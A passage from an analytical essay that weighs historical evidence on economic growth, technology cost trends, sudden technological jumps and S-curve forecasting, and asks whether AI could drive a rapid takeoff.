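| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 |
| 2010 | 10.91 | 7.02 |
| 2020 | 26.56 | 7.89 |

On doomsday itself, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

The population growth rate fell below what the curve required long before the population itself fell below the curve. According to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. By 1980, the formula required 2.1%, but the actual rate was about 1.8%. Because the population had been above the curve, it didn't drop below it until about 1995. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that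 this was still true in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break at around 2000. Anyone tracking the population instead of its growth rate would have noticed the slowdown about twenty years late.

Famine and crowding did not cause the break. People had fewer children as they became richer, which no earlier century's data could have revealed.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer proposed an economic explanation for the hyperbola. An invention costs the same to make no matter how many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Technology's growth rate is then gp, where p is population and g is research productivity per person.

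He also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population expands until income per person falls back to subsistence. Land is fixed, so only better technology lets it support more people. Population's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of technology's. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to population, which is the standard growth equation with r = 2.

Kremer's estimates broadly fit this. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then to the year 1, by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s. But many other things also increased over history, so he looked for a test that did not depend on time. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If population drives invention, the regions with more land, and so more people, should have had more advanced technology when contact resumed around 1500.

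| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Their technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the probability that four regions would fall into this order by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

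This is good evidence that the number of people matters, though those odds overstate it. A large landmass also has more species to domesticate and more kinds of climate, so land area could matter for reasons other than population. The model also puts population density in the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimated figure. A ranking of regions can't show that the feedback was strong enough for hyperbolic growth.

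### Plagues, conquests and a slowdown of 1,200 years

Kremer's figures also show many setbacks. World population did not grow between 200 and 400, between 1200 and 1300, or between 1600 and 1650, and it fell from 360 to 350 million in the fourteenth century. The Mongol conquests cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million. The Black Death killed a third of Europeans. In the seventeenth century, the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe, and the fall of the Ming dynasty reduced China's population by another 20 million.

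The table also shows a longer slowdown. Population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, then by less than 0.1% a year in every period until AD 1000. If the estimates are right, growth stayed below its earlier pace for 1,200 years and then accelerated again, so a slowdown since the 1960s does not by itself prove that acceleration is over. But the modern slowdown is already the longer of the two when measured by the amount of growth instead of years, because population has more than doubled since 1968 and rose by only about three quarters during the ancient slowdown.

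The record therefore supports the loose sense of "fractal", with fast and slow stretches that last from decades to more than a millennium. It can't support the strict sense, because the older estimates are centuries or millennia apart, which hides any short crises between them, and Kremer had only 37 growth periods to work with. Charts can smooth the record further by leaving out brief periods of negative growth, as AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* does.

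### A few exponential modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a series of exponential growth modes rather than a hyperbola. In his account, the world economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time, until a faster mode starts on a small scale and eventually takes over. His preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
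|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming took over abruptly, which Hanson attributes to competition with hunting for land and labour. Industry took over gradually because better farming freed workers for factories and better factories improved farming.

Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. Farming's doubling time was about 240 times shorter than hunting's, and industry's was about 150 times shorter than farming's. Hunting's was in turn about 160 times shorter than that of the animal brain growth before it. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. He thought such a mode could well arrive within the next century.

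Three ratios, one of them about brains, are limited evidence for that estimate. The estimate also changes with the model. Fitting four modes instead of three gave doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) had suggested between one month and four years. In another version of the paper's abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

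The four-mode version made one accurate prediction. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and output actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold growth. It also implies that the world is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year, but output took 19 years to double after 2000. The slowdown is therefore a problem for this model as well as for hyperbolic ones.

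The transitions may not have a common cause either. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* argues that climate change at the end of the last ice age triggered the shift to settled life and farming. If so, one of Hanson's few transitions depended on an outside shock, and the size and timing of that transition are a poor guide to the next.

His model also leads to a singularity if every mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and each is a hundred times faster than the last, because the durations then add up to a finite time. Such a sequence of exponential modes approximates a hyperbola in steps.

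### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, asks whether those steps could be random variation around one smooth trend. He starts from the usual economic account, in which output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology. Suppose one unit of each together produce one unit of output. A generation later, reinvestment has added one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation adds 4 units to each input, so there are 6 of each and output is 36, and after another round output is 1,764.

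Output grew 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. Economists usually model steady growth by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, unaffected by output. Roodman finds that when output feeds back into every factor in the model, constant positive growth essentially never happens.

His statistical model, in simplified form, is:

growth rate of output = sY^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s sets the pace of growth and δ allows for steady depreciation. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. It equals r − 1 in the standard growth equation, so growth is hyperbolic if B is above 0. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. The shocks have lasting effects, because an economy shrunk by a plague also grows more slowly afterwards.

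Simulated histories from Roodman's model look much like the real one, including what he calls "statistical Black Deaths", but their timing depends heavily on chance. In one of twenty simulations starting in 10,000 BC, output reaches infinity by 3000 BC, while in some it has not done so by AD 5000. From actual output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for reaching infinity, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 of never reaching it. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* calculates that the model gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043.

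Such certainty comes from assuming the model is right, and recent data suggest it is not. Roodman fitted the model to the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell among the simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in roughly 90% or more of them, while the four figures since 1990 all fell toward the low end. If the model were correct, the highs and lows would be scattered at random, but they cluster into a nineteenth-century boom and a recent slowdown.

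If B is 0.55, a singularity 28 years away would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but growth had averaged about 3.7% since 2000. The projected date has also moved later as data were added. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median was 2031, and 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later.

Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could spike or plunge, and he does not expect infinite output. Inventions take time to spread, and this delay rules out infinity just as Ord's minimum generation time does. In one of his simulations, where growth also uses up natural resources, output shoots upward and then collapses to almost nothing.

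### What the ancient data can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution and concludes that most of the data are too unreliable to show one. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

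One uncertain number can make the early acceleration disappear. In the discussion under the post, Paul Christiano points out that the comparison between growth before and after AD 1 is sensitive to an error of a factor of 1.5 in that year's population. Applying such an error to Kremer's figures gives the following:

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
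|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

With Kremer's number, growth sped up after AD 1. With the higher number, it slowed down.

Garfinkel therefore thinks that a single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well. On this view, growth was slow and irregular before the transition and much faster afterwards, with no long-standing tendency to accelerate. He suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of invention in early growth. Farmers also grew more food by clearing land, and after 1500 they gained potatoes and maize from the Americas, a gain unlikely to be repeated.

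Christiano accepts the criticism of the ancient data but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. The more reliable figures since 1500 show acceleration continuing for centuries, and he thinks a model with three separate exponentials fits them very poorly, even though it has more adjustable parameters. Garfinkel replies that a transition between two kinds of economy doesn't have to look like a sum of exponentials.

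Both accounts predict acceleration in the centuries since 1500, so data from that period can't settle which better describes technological progress. The accounts differ about what comes after the acceleration. A completed transition would cause growth to level off, as it has since the 1960s, so the slowdown gives Garfinkel's account a modest advantage.

In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Roodman asked what "fits" means. Suppose someone claims that population follows some curve f(t) plus an error e. If e can be anything, f can be an exponential, an S-curve, the Manhattan skyline or a "fractal squiggle", and the model will still match the data perfectly, because e accounts for every difference. The claim can be tested only once someone specifies how the errors should behave, for example that they are independent and average zero. An S-curve that levels off in 1950 would then fail, since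 every later error would be positive.

Roodman's own model can be put to a test of this kind, and it fails because its errors cluster. Hanson's curves can't be tested this way, because they leave waves of 500 to 1,500 years unexplained and he gives no rule for how large or long such waves may be. The claim that growth is fractal needs the same kind of rule before it can be tested.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

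One explanation is that the feedback loop between people and ideas broke. For most of history, higher output meant more people. Then births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, and extra output raised living standards instead. Kremer allowed for this, noting that rising income, not war or disease, had pulled population growth below the trend. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the broken loop explains two facts that seem to conflict. Total output has accelerated over 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. If ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's growth equation, steady technological growth requires a growing population.

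American history is hard to reconcile with this account. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. The usual reply is that a rising share of people went into research and that the country also used ideas from abroad. That could hide the effect of slower population growth for a long time, but the share of people doing research can't rise forever.

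A second possible explanation for the slowdown is Garfinkel's completed transition. A third is that technology is running out of easy gains, and Roodman mentions that people first walked on the Moon half a century ago. He also leaves open the possibility that the slowdown is a pause of about a century, like earlier pauses.

Mismeasurement is a weaker explanation. Official figures miss many improvements in quality, so the economist Brad DeLong added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000. That adds only 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, far too little to put it back on Roodman's curve.

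If growth stopped accelerating because output no longer produced more researchers, AI that does research could restart the acceleration, since extra output could buy more AI. If the easy ideas are gone, AI would also have to overcome the difficulty of finding new ones. The long-run data favour the population explanation over pure chance, but they can't show whether AI will be a good enough substitute for people.

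### Whether AI shows up in growth yet

World output grew by a little over 3% in 2024 and again in 2025, no faster than in the 2010s. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. These figures show no sign that AI has changed the overall growth rate. A small rise would be hard to interpret, because spending on building data centres counts as output whether or not the AI they run makes anyone more productive.

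Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argues that bottlenecks are why even rapidly improving technologies have had little effect on growth. Computing power had been doubling every two years for half a century when he wrote, but training people who understood both computers and a particular business took as long as ever. He argued that a technology can raise growth quickly only if it improves almost every form of capital, enough to make even the worst investments people fund much more profitable. He thought no single invention was likely to do that, though many together might over about 150 years.

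Ordinary growth is nevertheless weak evidence about the next decade. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about ten. If it doubled every year from a starting share of 0.1%, it would take nearly seven years to reach 10%. In the first year it would add only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, which is smaller than many revisions to growth figures.

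## What performance records of individual technologies show

Figures for the whole economy combine thousands of technologies, and the oldest figures are little better than guesses. Individual technologies have shorter but much better records, often with a price for every year. There are also enough of these records to test a formula properly, by forecasting the later years of each record from only the earlier years and measuring the errors.

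### Rival formulas for falling costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran this test on six formulas. They used every suitable record they could find, which gave them 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of production figures and inflation-adjusted costs. Three of the formulas are simple:

- Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling by a constant percentage every year.
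- Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, has cost falling by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles.
- Goddard's law ties cost to the current year's production, so all progress comes from economies of scale.

The other three formulas combine or adjust these. Forecasts from Wright's law were the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was less accurate at short range. One formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

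"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" reports that the square root of the logarithmic forecast error grows by about 2.5% a year. Errors in predicted cost are larger than that figure suggests. The paper's equation gives a typical cost error of about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 3 after twenty.

Wright's and Moore's laws did about equally well because production in nearly every record grew roughly exponentially. Suppose cumulative production doubles and cost falls by 20% every two years. Both laws then fit perfectly. Their predictions differ only if production departs from its exponential trend. If cumulative production started doubling every six months, Wright's law would imply a 59% fall in cost over the next two years, while Moore's law would still imply 20%.

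This is a serious limitation for the takeoff debate. If AI multiplied the amount of research, effort would depart from its old trend. These records contain few such departures and show steady progress while effort grew steadily. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), did not distinguish between the two laws either. It found that when one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

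### Steady drift plus random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far a simple trend can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change in cost, and is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The volatility K is the size of a typical shock. A straight line drawn through the data implies that costs will return to the line after a bad year, whereas in a random walk the setback is permanent and progress continues from the new level. Forecasts from the random walk were more accurate on average than those from the straight line, especially at short range.

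The table below converts their estimates into percentages. If the shocks follow a bell curve, about two years in three should fall within the range in the last column.

| Technology | Years of data | Typical yearly change in cost | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | −81% to −1% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | −52% to −23% |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | −22% to +5% |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | −4% to 0% |
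| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | −6% to +8% |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | 20 | +14% | −9% to +42% |

Technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this, though they suggest that research may trade off risk against return. A stall in a very fast-improving technology is therefore weak evidence that its trend has broken. On these figures, the cost of DNA sequencing more than halves in a typical year, but in about one year in six it would hardly fall or would rise.

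A random walk with drift is an exact version of a "rough exponential", and it is partly fractal in the strict sense. The accumulated shocks are fractal, but the drift is not, because it grows in proportion to time rather than to its square root. For solar modules, the drift outweighs the shocks only over periods longer than two to four years. Solar prices therefore look mostly like noise from month to month but like an exponential over thirty years.

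To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for up to twenty years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with time as the model predicts, provided that a good year makes the next year somewhat more likely to be good. They had to choose the strength of that link to match the size of the errors, but one value worked at every range, which was not guaranteed.

The forecast errors gave no strong support to long memory, in which fast and slow periods persist over very long intervals. They also showed little sign of the extreme shocks that would follow from power-law jump sizes, as in some of Silverberg and Verspagen's simulations. Forecasts improved when they used up to sixteen years of data instead of four. If most of these technologies had been accelerating sharply or levelling off, the older data would have been misleading.

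Progress was slightly slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than eleven years ahead, although few records are long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond also cite studies of computers over longer periods that found super-exponential improvement, so a constant rate may describe progress well only over spans of fifty years or less.

### A forecast for solar power

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The drift was −0.10 a year and the volatility 0.15, both on a logarithmic scale, based on 33 yearly changes. If each year's shock were independent, the variance of the forecast after τ years would be:

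0.15² × (τ + τ²/33)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which pile up one year at a time. The second comes from uncertainty about the drift itself. If the true drift differs slightly from the estimate, the forecast goes further wrong every year. Allowing for the link between neighbouring years makes the long-range uncertainty more than a third wider, and Farmer and Lafond's full formula then gives these figures in 2013 dollars:

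| Year | Median price per watt | 95% range | Chance of a price above 2013's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20–1.25 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 | 5% |

The top of the forecast range is less than twice the bottom after one year, but more than fifty times the bottom after seventeen. The chance of no progress still shrinks over time, because expected progress grows faster than the uncertainty. By 2024 wholesale solar modules cost roughly 10 cents a watt, well below the median forecast but inside the range.

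The two terms in the brackets are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the trend contributes more to the variance than all the future shocks combined. With five years of data, uncertainty about the trend accounts for four fifths of the variance in a twenty-year forecast, even if the technology keeps following the same random process.

### Technologies without a record

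These samples favour successful technologies. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, which excludes any technology that a company abandoned after three years or never sold. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, among them nuclear electricity, petrol and sugar. That is reasonable for testing how far to trust an established trend, but it gives little indication of how likely a new technology is to develop one.

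Predicting which technologies will succeed is much harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviews the breakthroughs that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* predicted and finds that the forecasts were poor. Farmer and Lafond report that, for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three, even though the technology already existed.

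The sample is also narrower than it looks. Of the 53 improving technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972. Those records therefore end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised raw material costs across the industry. A few more years of data might have made progress look considerably less steady.

### The search for sudden jumps

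Short cost records could also miss rare, very large jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for such jumps. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, online questions and a cash bounty (AI Impacts, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). They then chose cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data, which left 38 trends in about 21 areas.

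One way to measure a jump in performance is to extend the previous trend, as a straight line or an exponential, and count how many years the same gain would have taken. By this measure, the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, made a jump of about 19 years in 1956, when it raised the airspeed record by about 310 mph after average gains of 16 mph a year.

Researchers found 88 jumps in the performance of individual technologies that were each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to at least a century. Many occurred in trends too sparse or erratic to predict what would come next. Only ten events clearly broke an established trend by a century or more.

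Nuclear weapons are the best-known of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to about twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. But the early bombs did not make explosions cheaper. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920, while the same energy from an early atomic bomb cost $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of the Manhattan Project's cost.

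The jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons gives little support to Yudkowsky's analogy between AI and a chain reaction. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the analogy concerns a single pile of uranium, not the power of weapons. That power jumped mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The jump is good evidence that a new physical principle can produce an enormous leap, but little evidence about whether intelligence has a threshold.

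The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is more directly relevant to the singularity debate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially. But the largest British warships had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The ship lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for four decades. The hyperbola had fitted past ship sizes better than an exponential, but ships stopped following it around the date when it predicted infinite size.

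Some jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Planes became faster and flew further every year from 1903, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until a plane could make the whole trip. In 1919 the first non-stop flight crossed at about four times the speed of the best liner. Grace notes that people could have predicted some such jumps. Rockets, for example, were gaining speed faster than planes, and any ballistic missile able to cross the ocean has to travel at thousands of miles an hour. This fits both Yudkowsky's point that smooth progress can have abrupt effects and Christiano's expectation of visible precursors.

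### How common jumps are

AI Impacts found clear jumps of a century or more of progress in 32% of the trends it studied. These jumps occurred roughly once per trend per thousand years and, on average, accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, these figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates for technology in general. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those survived closer study, as its author supposes, the share would be 8%.

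How often a trend jumps depends heavily on what is measured. Grace finds an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in product features, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in everything else. The sizes of structures, ships and bridges jump when someone with enough money decides to build a huge one. Measures closer to a product's purpose were much smoother. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

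AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason, which is that when people care about a measure, they search hard for ways to improve it and usually find plenty of small ones. This would also explain why Farmer and Lafond saw so few extreme shocks, since cost is what most producers care about. The same reasoning makes a sudden jump in the overall usefulness of AI less likely than a jump in some narrow ability. But nobody cared about the explosive power of uranium until physicists discovered fission, and a similar surprise would be possible in AI if Byrnes is right that intelligence has an undiscovered core.

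The survey also suggests that progress does not always stall after a spurt. Fifteen of the 38 trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one of these sharp changes coincided with a jump. After a ceramic superconductor broke the temperature record in 1987, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. A jump may therefore be the first sign of a faster period, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The faster period may also be short. Egyptian builders raised the record height from 13 metres to 146.5 with five pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

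### What kept Moore's law going

Moore's law is the usual example of smooth exponential progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, but no single method could have kept that up. Manufacturers shrank transistors until leakage and heat became serious problems, then introduced strained silicon in 2003, new insulating materials in 2007, upright transistors in 2012 and extreme ultraviolet light for printing chips in 2019. Each method had limits, and growth stayed smooth because the next one was ready in time. Progress was less smooth on other measures of the same chips, such as clock speed, which had risen rapidly for decades but almost stopped rising around 2005.

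The research effort behind the curve also kept growing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. This number rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Progress per researcher therefore fell by nearly 7% a year. By 2014, a research effort the size of 1971's would have doubled chip density only about once every 36 years.

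Research effort doubled about four times in those 43 years, while chip density doubled more than twenty times. People often cite these figures as evidence against runaway growth, and they do show that constant growth took rapidly growing effort. They also show very large returns, with about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, well above the one-for-one threshold in Forethought's models. If every doubling in density had also doubled the amount of research, progress would have accelerated. It did not, because denser chips never replaced the researchers and factories that produced them.

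It is also unclear how much of the progress the extra spending caused. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, compares chips with two other fields:

| Field | Research spending, 1965 | Research spending, 2004 | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | $125 million | $28 billion | 35% |
| Turbines | $150 million | $9 billion | 4% |
| Drugs | $150 million | $51 billion | under 1% |

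Spending on drugs grew even faster than spending on chips, but drugs improved very little by this measure. Magee thinks spending tends to follow success, because better products bring in more revenue. He attributes the differences to the technologies themselves. For example, chips improve as their parts get smaller, while many energy technologies improve by getting bigger and soon become too big to be practical. This would limit what large numbers of AI researchers could achieve in some fields, even if they worked well in others.

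Magee disputes the popular explanation that Moore's law held because the whole industry planned around it. He says information processing had been improving in line with the law for about fifty years before Moore's forecast. He also counts more than forty other technologies with exponential trends, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year, none of which anyone had predicted. He asks whether a similar prediction for batteries in 1965 would have produced an electric car battery small enough to hold in one hand.

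### Why the airspeed record stopped

The airspeed record also rose through a series of propulsion methods. Propeller planes gave way to jets, and the SR-71 spy plane had engines that worked partly as ramjets at top speed. After the Fairey Delta 2 raised the record sharply in 1956, the average yearly gain went from 16 mph to 129 mph. In July 1976 an SR-71 reached 2,193 mph, a record that still stands. If the record had kept rising by 129 mph a year, it would now be more than 8,600 mph.

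Faster flight was physically possible. The rocket-powered X-15 had reached about 4,500 mph in 1967, but a bomber had to carry it into the air, so it doesn't count for this record. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the stop to the limits of the last type of engine and a lack of economic and political will to develop another. Each new generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next, but very fast planes had few uses that missiles, satellites or cheaper planes could not serve.

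In the early 1970s, a chart of airspeed would have looked at least as promising as a chart of transistor counts. Both charts consisted of successive S-curves, and neither showed whether anyone would pay for the technology needed to produce the next one.

### Predicting where growth will level off

Forecasters who expect a trend to level off usually fit an S-curve to estimate the ceiling, but the estimate can be badly wrong. When Magee fitted one to the data in Moore's original article, he got a ceiling below 10,000 components per chip. By 2008, chips had around a billion.

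*A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), shows that such errors are systematic. Wagenvoort simulated growth that followed an S-curve, added noise and applied the standard fitting methods to the early part. The estimated ceilings varied widely and tended to be too low. This bias appeared with several kinds of S-curve and noise, and it could persist even when the data covered 30% of the curve. His correction uses simulations to measure and remove the bias, but it works only if the analyst knows what kind of process produced the data.

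An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential until late in its growth. At a tenth of the ceiling, the two differ by only about 10%. Solar prices commonly move more than that in a single year, so random noise can easily determine where a fitted curve bends.

Real S-curves are also lopsided. Wagenvoort collected 120 histories of growth, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, and found that this equation fitted them best:

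dQ/dt = kQ(1 − (Q/L)^β), with β about 2/3

Q is the current level and L is the ceiling. With β equal to 1, this is the ordinary logistic curve. With β equal to 2/3, growth starts to slow earlier but takes longer to stop. At a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen by 22%. A forecaster who assumed a logistic curve would conclude from this fall that the current level was 22% of the ceiling, and would expect less than a fivefold increase when a tenfold one remained.

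Solar power is the best-documented case of this mistake. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed new installations levelling off almost at once, but they kept growing. Wagenvoort reports that projections for solar were often too low by a factor of 10 to 20. The agency's outlooks are presented as scenarios based on stated policy assumptions and are not strictly forecasts, but governments and investors used them to plan. Solar's share of the world's electricity rose from 3% in 2020 to 7% in 2024. Wagenvoort's median forecast is that solar will supply about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, roughly as much useful energy as the world now consumes in all forms, with a 90% range from 13,000 to 470,000.

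Most of his histories concern adoption, which must level off once everyone who wants a technology has it. Performance has no such ceiling, and when Magee measured it per unit of cost or weight, he found noisy exponentials without visible limits. Evidence that adoption will level off is therefore a poor reason to expect a technology to stop improving.

The failure of so many predicted plateaus does not mean that a trend will continue. For trends whose causes nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends assuming that they will last about as long as they already have. The forecast then depends on when the trend began. In 1976, this rule would have given the airspeed record another 73 years of growth if the trend began with the Wright brothers, or another 20 if it began with the Fairey Delta 2, but the record has not risen since. However, people did understand much of what drove airspeed,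 and anyone who knew the limits of the engines and the size of the market for faster planes could have made a better forecast than the rule.

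## What engineers have learned from building large systems

Engineers who build a technology often know which part of it is holding back the rest, which a chart of past performance doesn't show. Many of them doubt that AI could improve suddenly, because in their experience large systems get better through many small changes. Their evidence is less systematic than price records, and most of it comes from before AI could write software.

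### The argument from experience

Brian Tomasik, one of Bostrom's critics, makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He expects a soft takeoff, partly because nearly every AI advance he knew of had been a small step. He thought the most important ones might halve error rates, which can be worth a lot of money but is far short of the many factors of ten that a hard takeoff requires. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the current AI boom in 2012, fits his estimate. Its error rate in a leading image-recognition contest was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

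Tomasik also questions why growth should speed up once AI can redesign itself. Human engineers improve programs that are much simpler than their own brains, and they have a working example of greater intelligence to aim for. An AI of human ability would have to improve a system as complex as itself without such an example. He compares this AI to a company that has caught up with the market leader by studying it and then has to come up with its own ideas.

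That argument is strong for language models, which learn mostly from human writing, but weaker for systems that can measure their own success. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero. This DeepMind program learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and far surpassed human players within three days. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program didn't need a better player to learn from.

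Large systems are also hard to change radically. Tomasik thinks startups can innovate faster than big companies partly because they have less old software and fewer established procedures to work around. A self-improving AI could set up the equivalent of startups inside itself, but proving a new design and moving everything over to it might still take a long time.

Tomasik's remaining point is that extra workers bring diminishing returns. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and fifty people form 1,225. In a 1999 chess match that MIRI describes, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who had chosen their moves together online. Yudkowsky blames their loss on the slowness of human speech, which wouldn't hold back AI agents to the same extent. Tomasik still suspects that 10 to 50 times the funding would make AI research at least ten times faster, which means a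 λ of about 0.6 or more in Jones's growth equation.

These observations concern how much progress a given amount of thinking produces. They don't settle how fast that progress would come in calendar time. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do a century of thinking in less than four days. Tomasik calls the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them perhaps the strongest arguments for a rapid takeoff. He adds that any rich group close to the frontier would have the same advantages, so one project wouldn't necessarily get far ahead.

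### Hanson's nine years in AI

Hanson spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*. In a post that Tomasik quotes, he recalls never seeing one choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He found that getting many details right mattered more.

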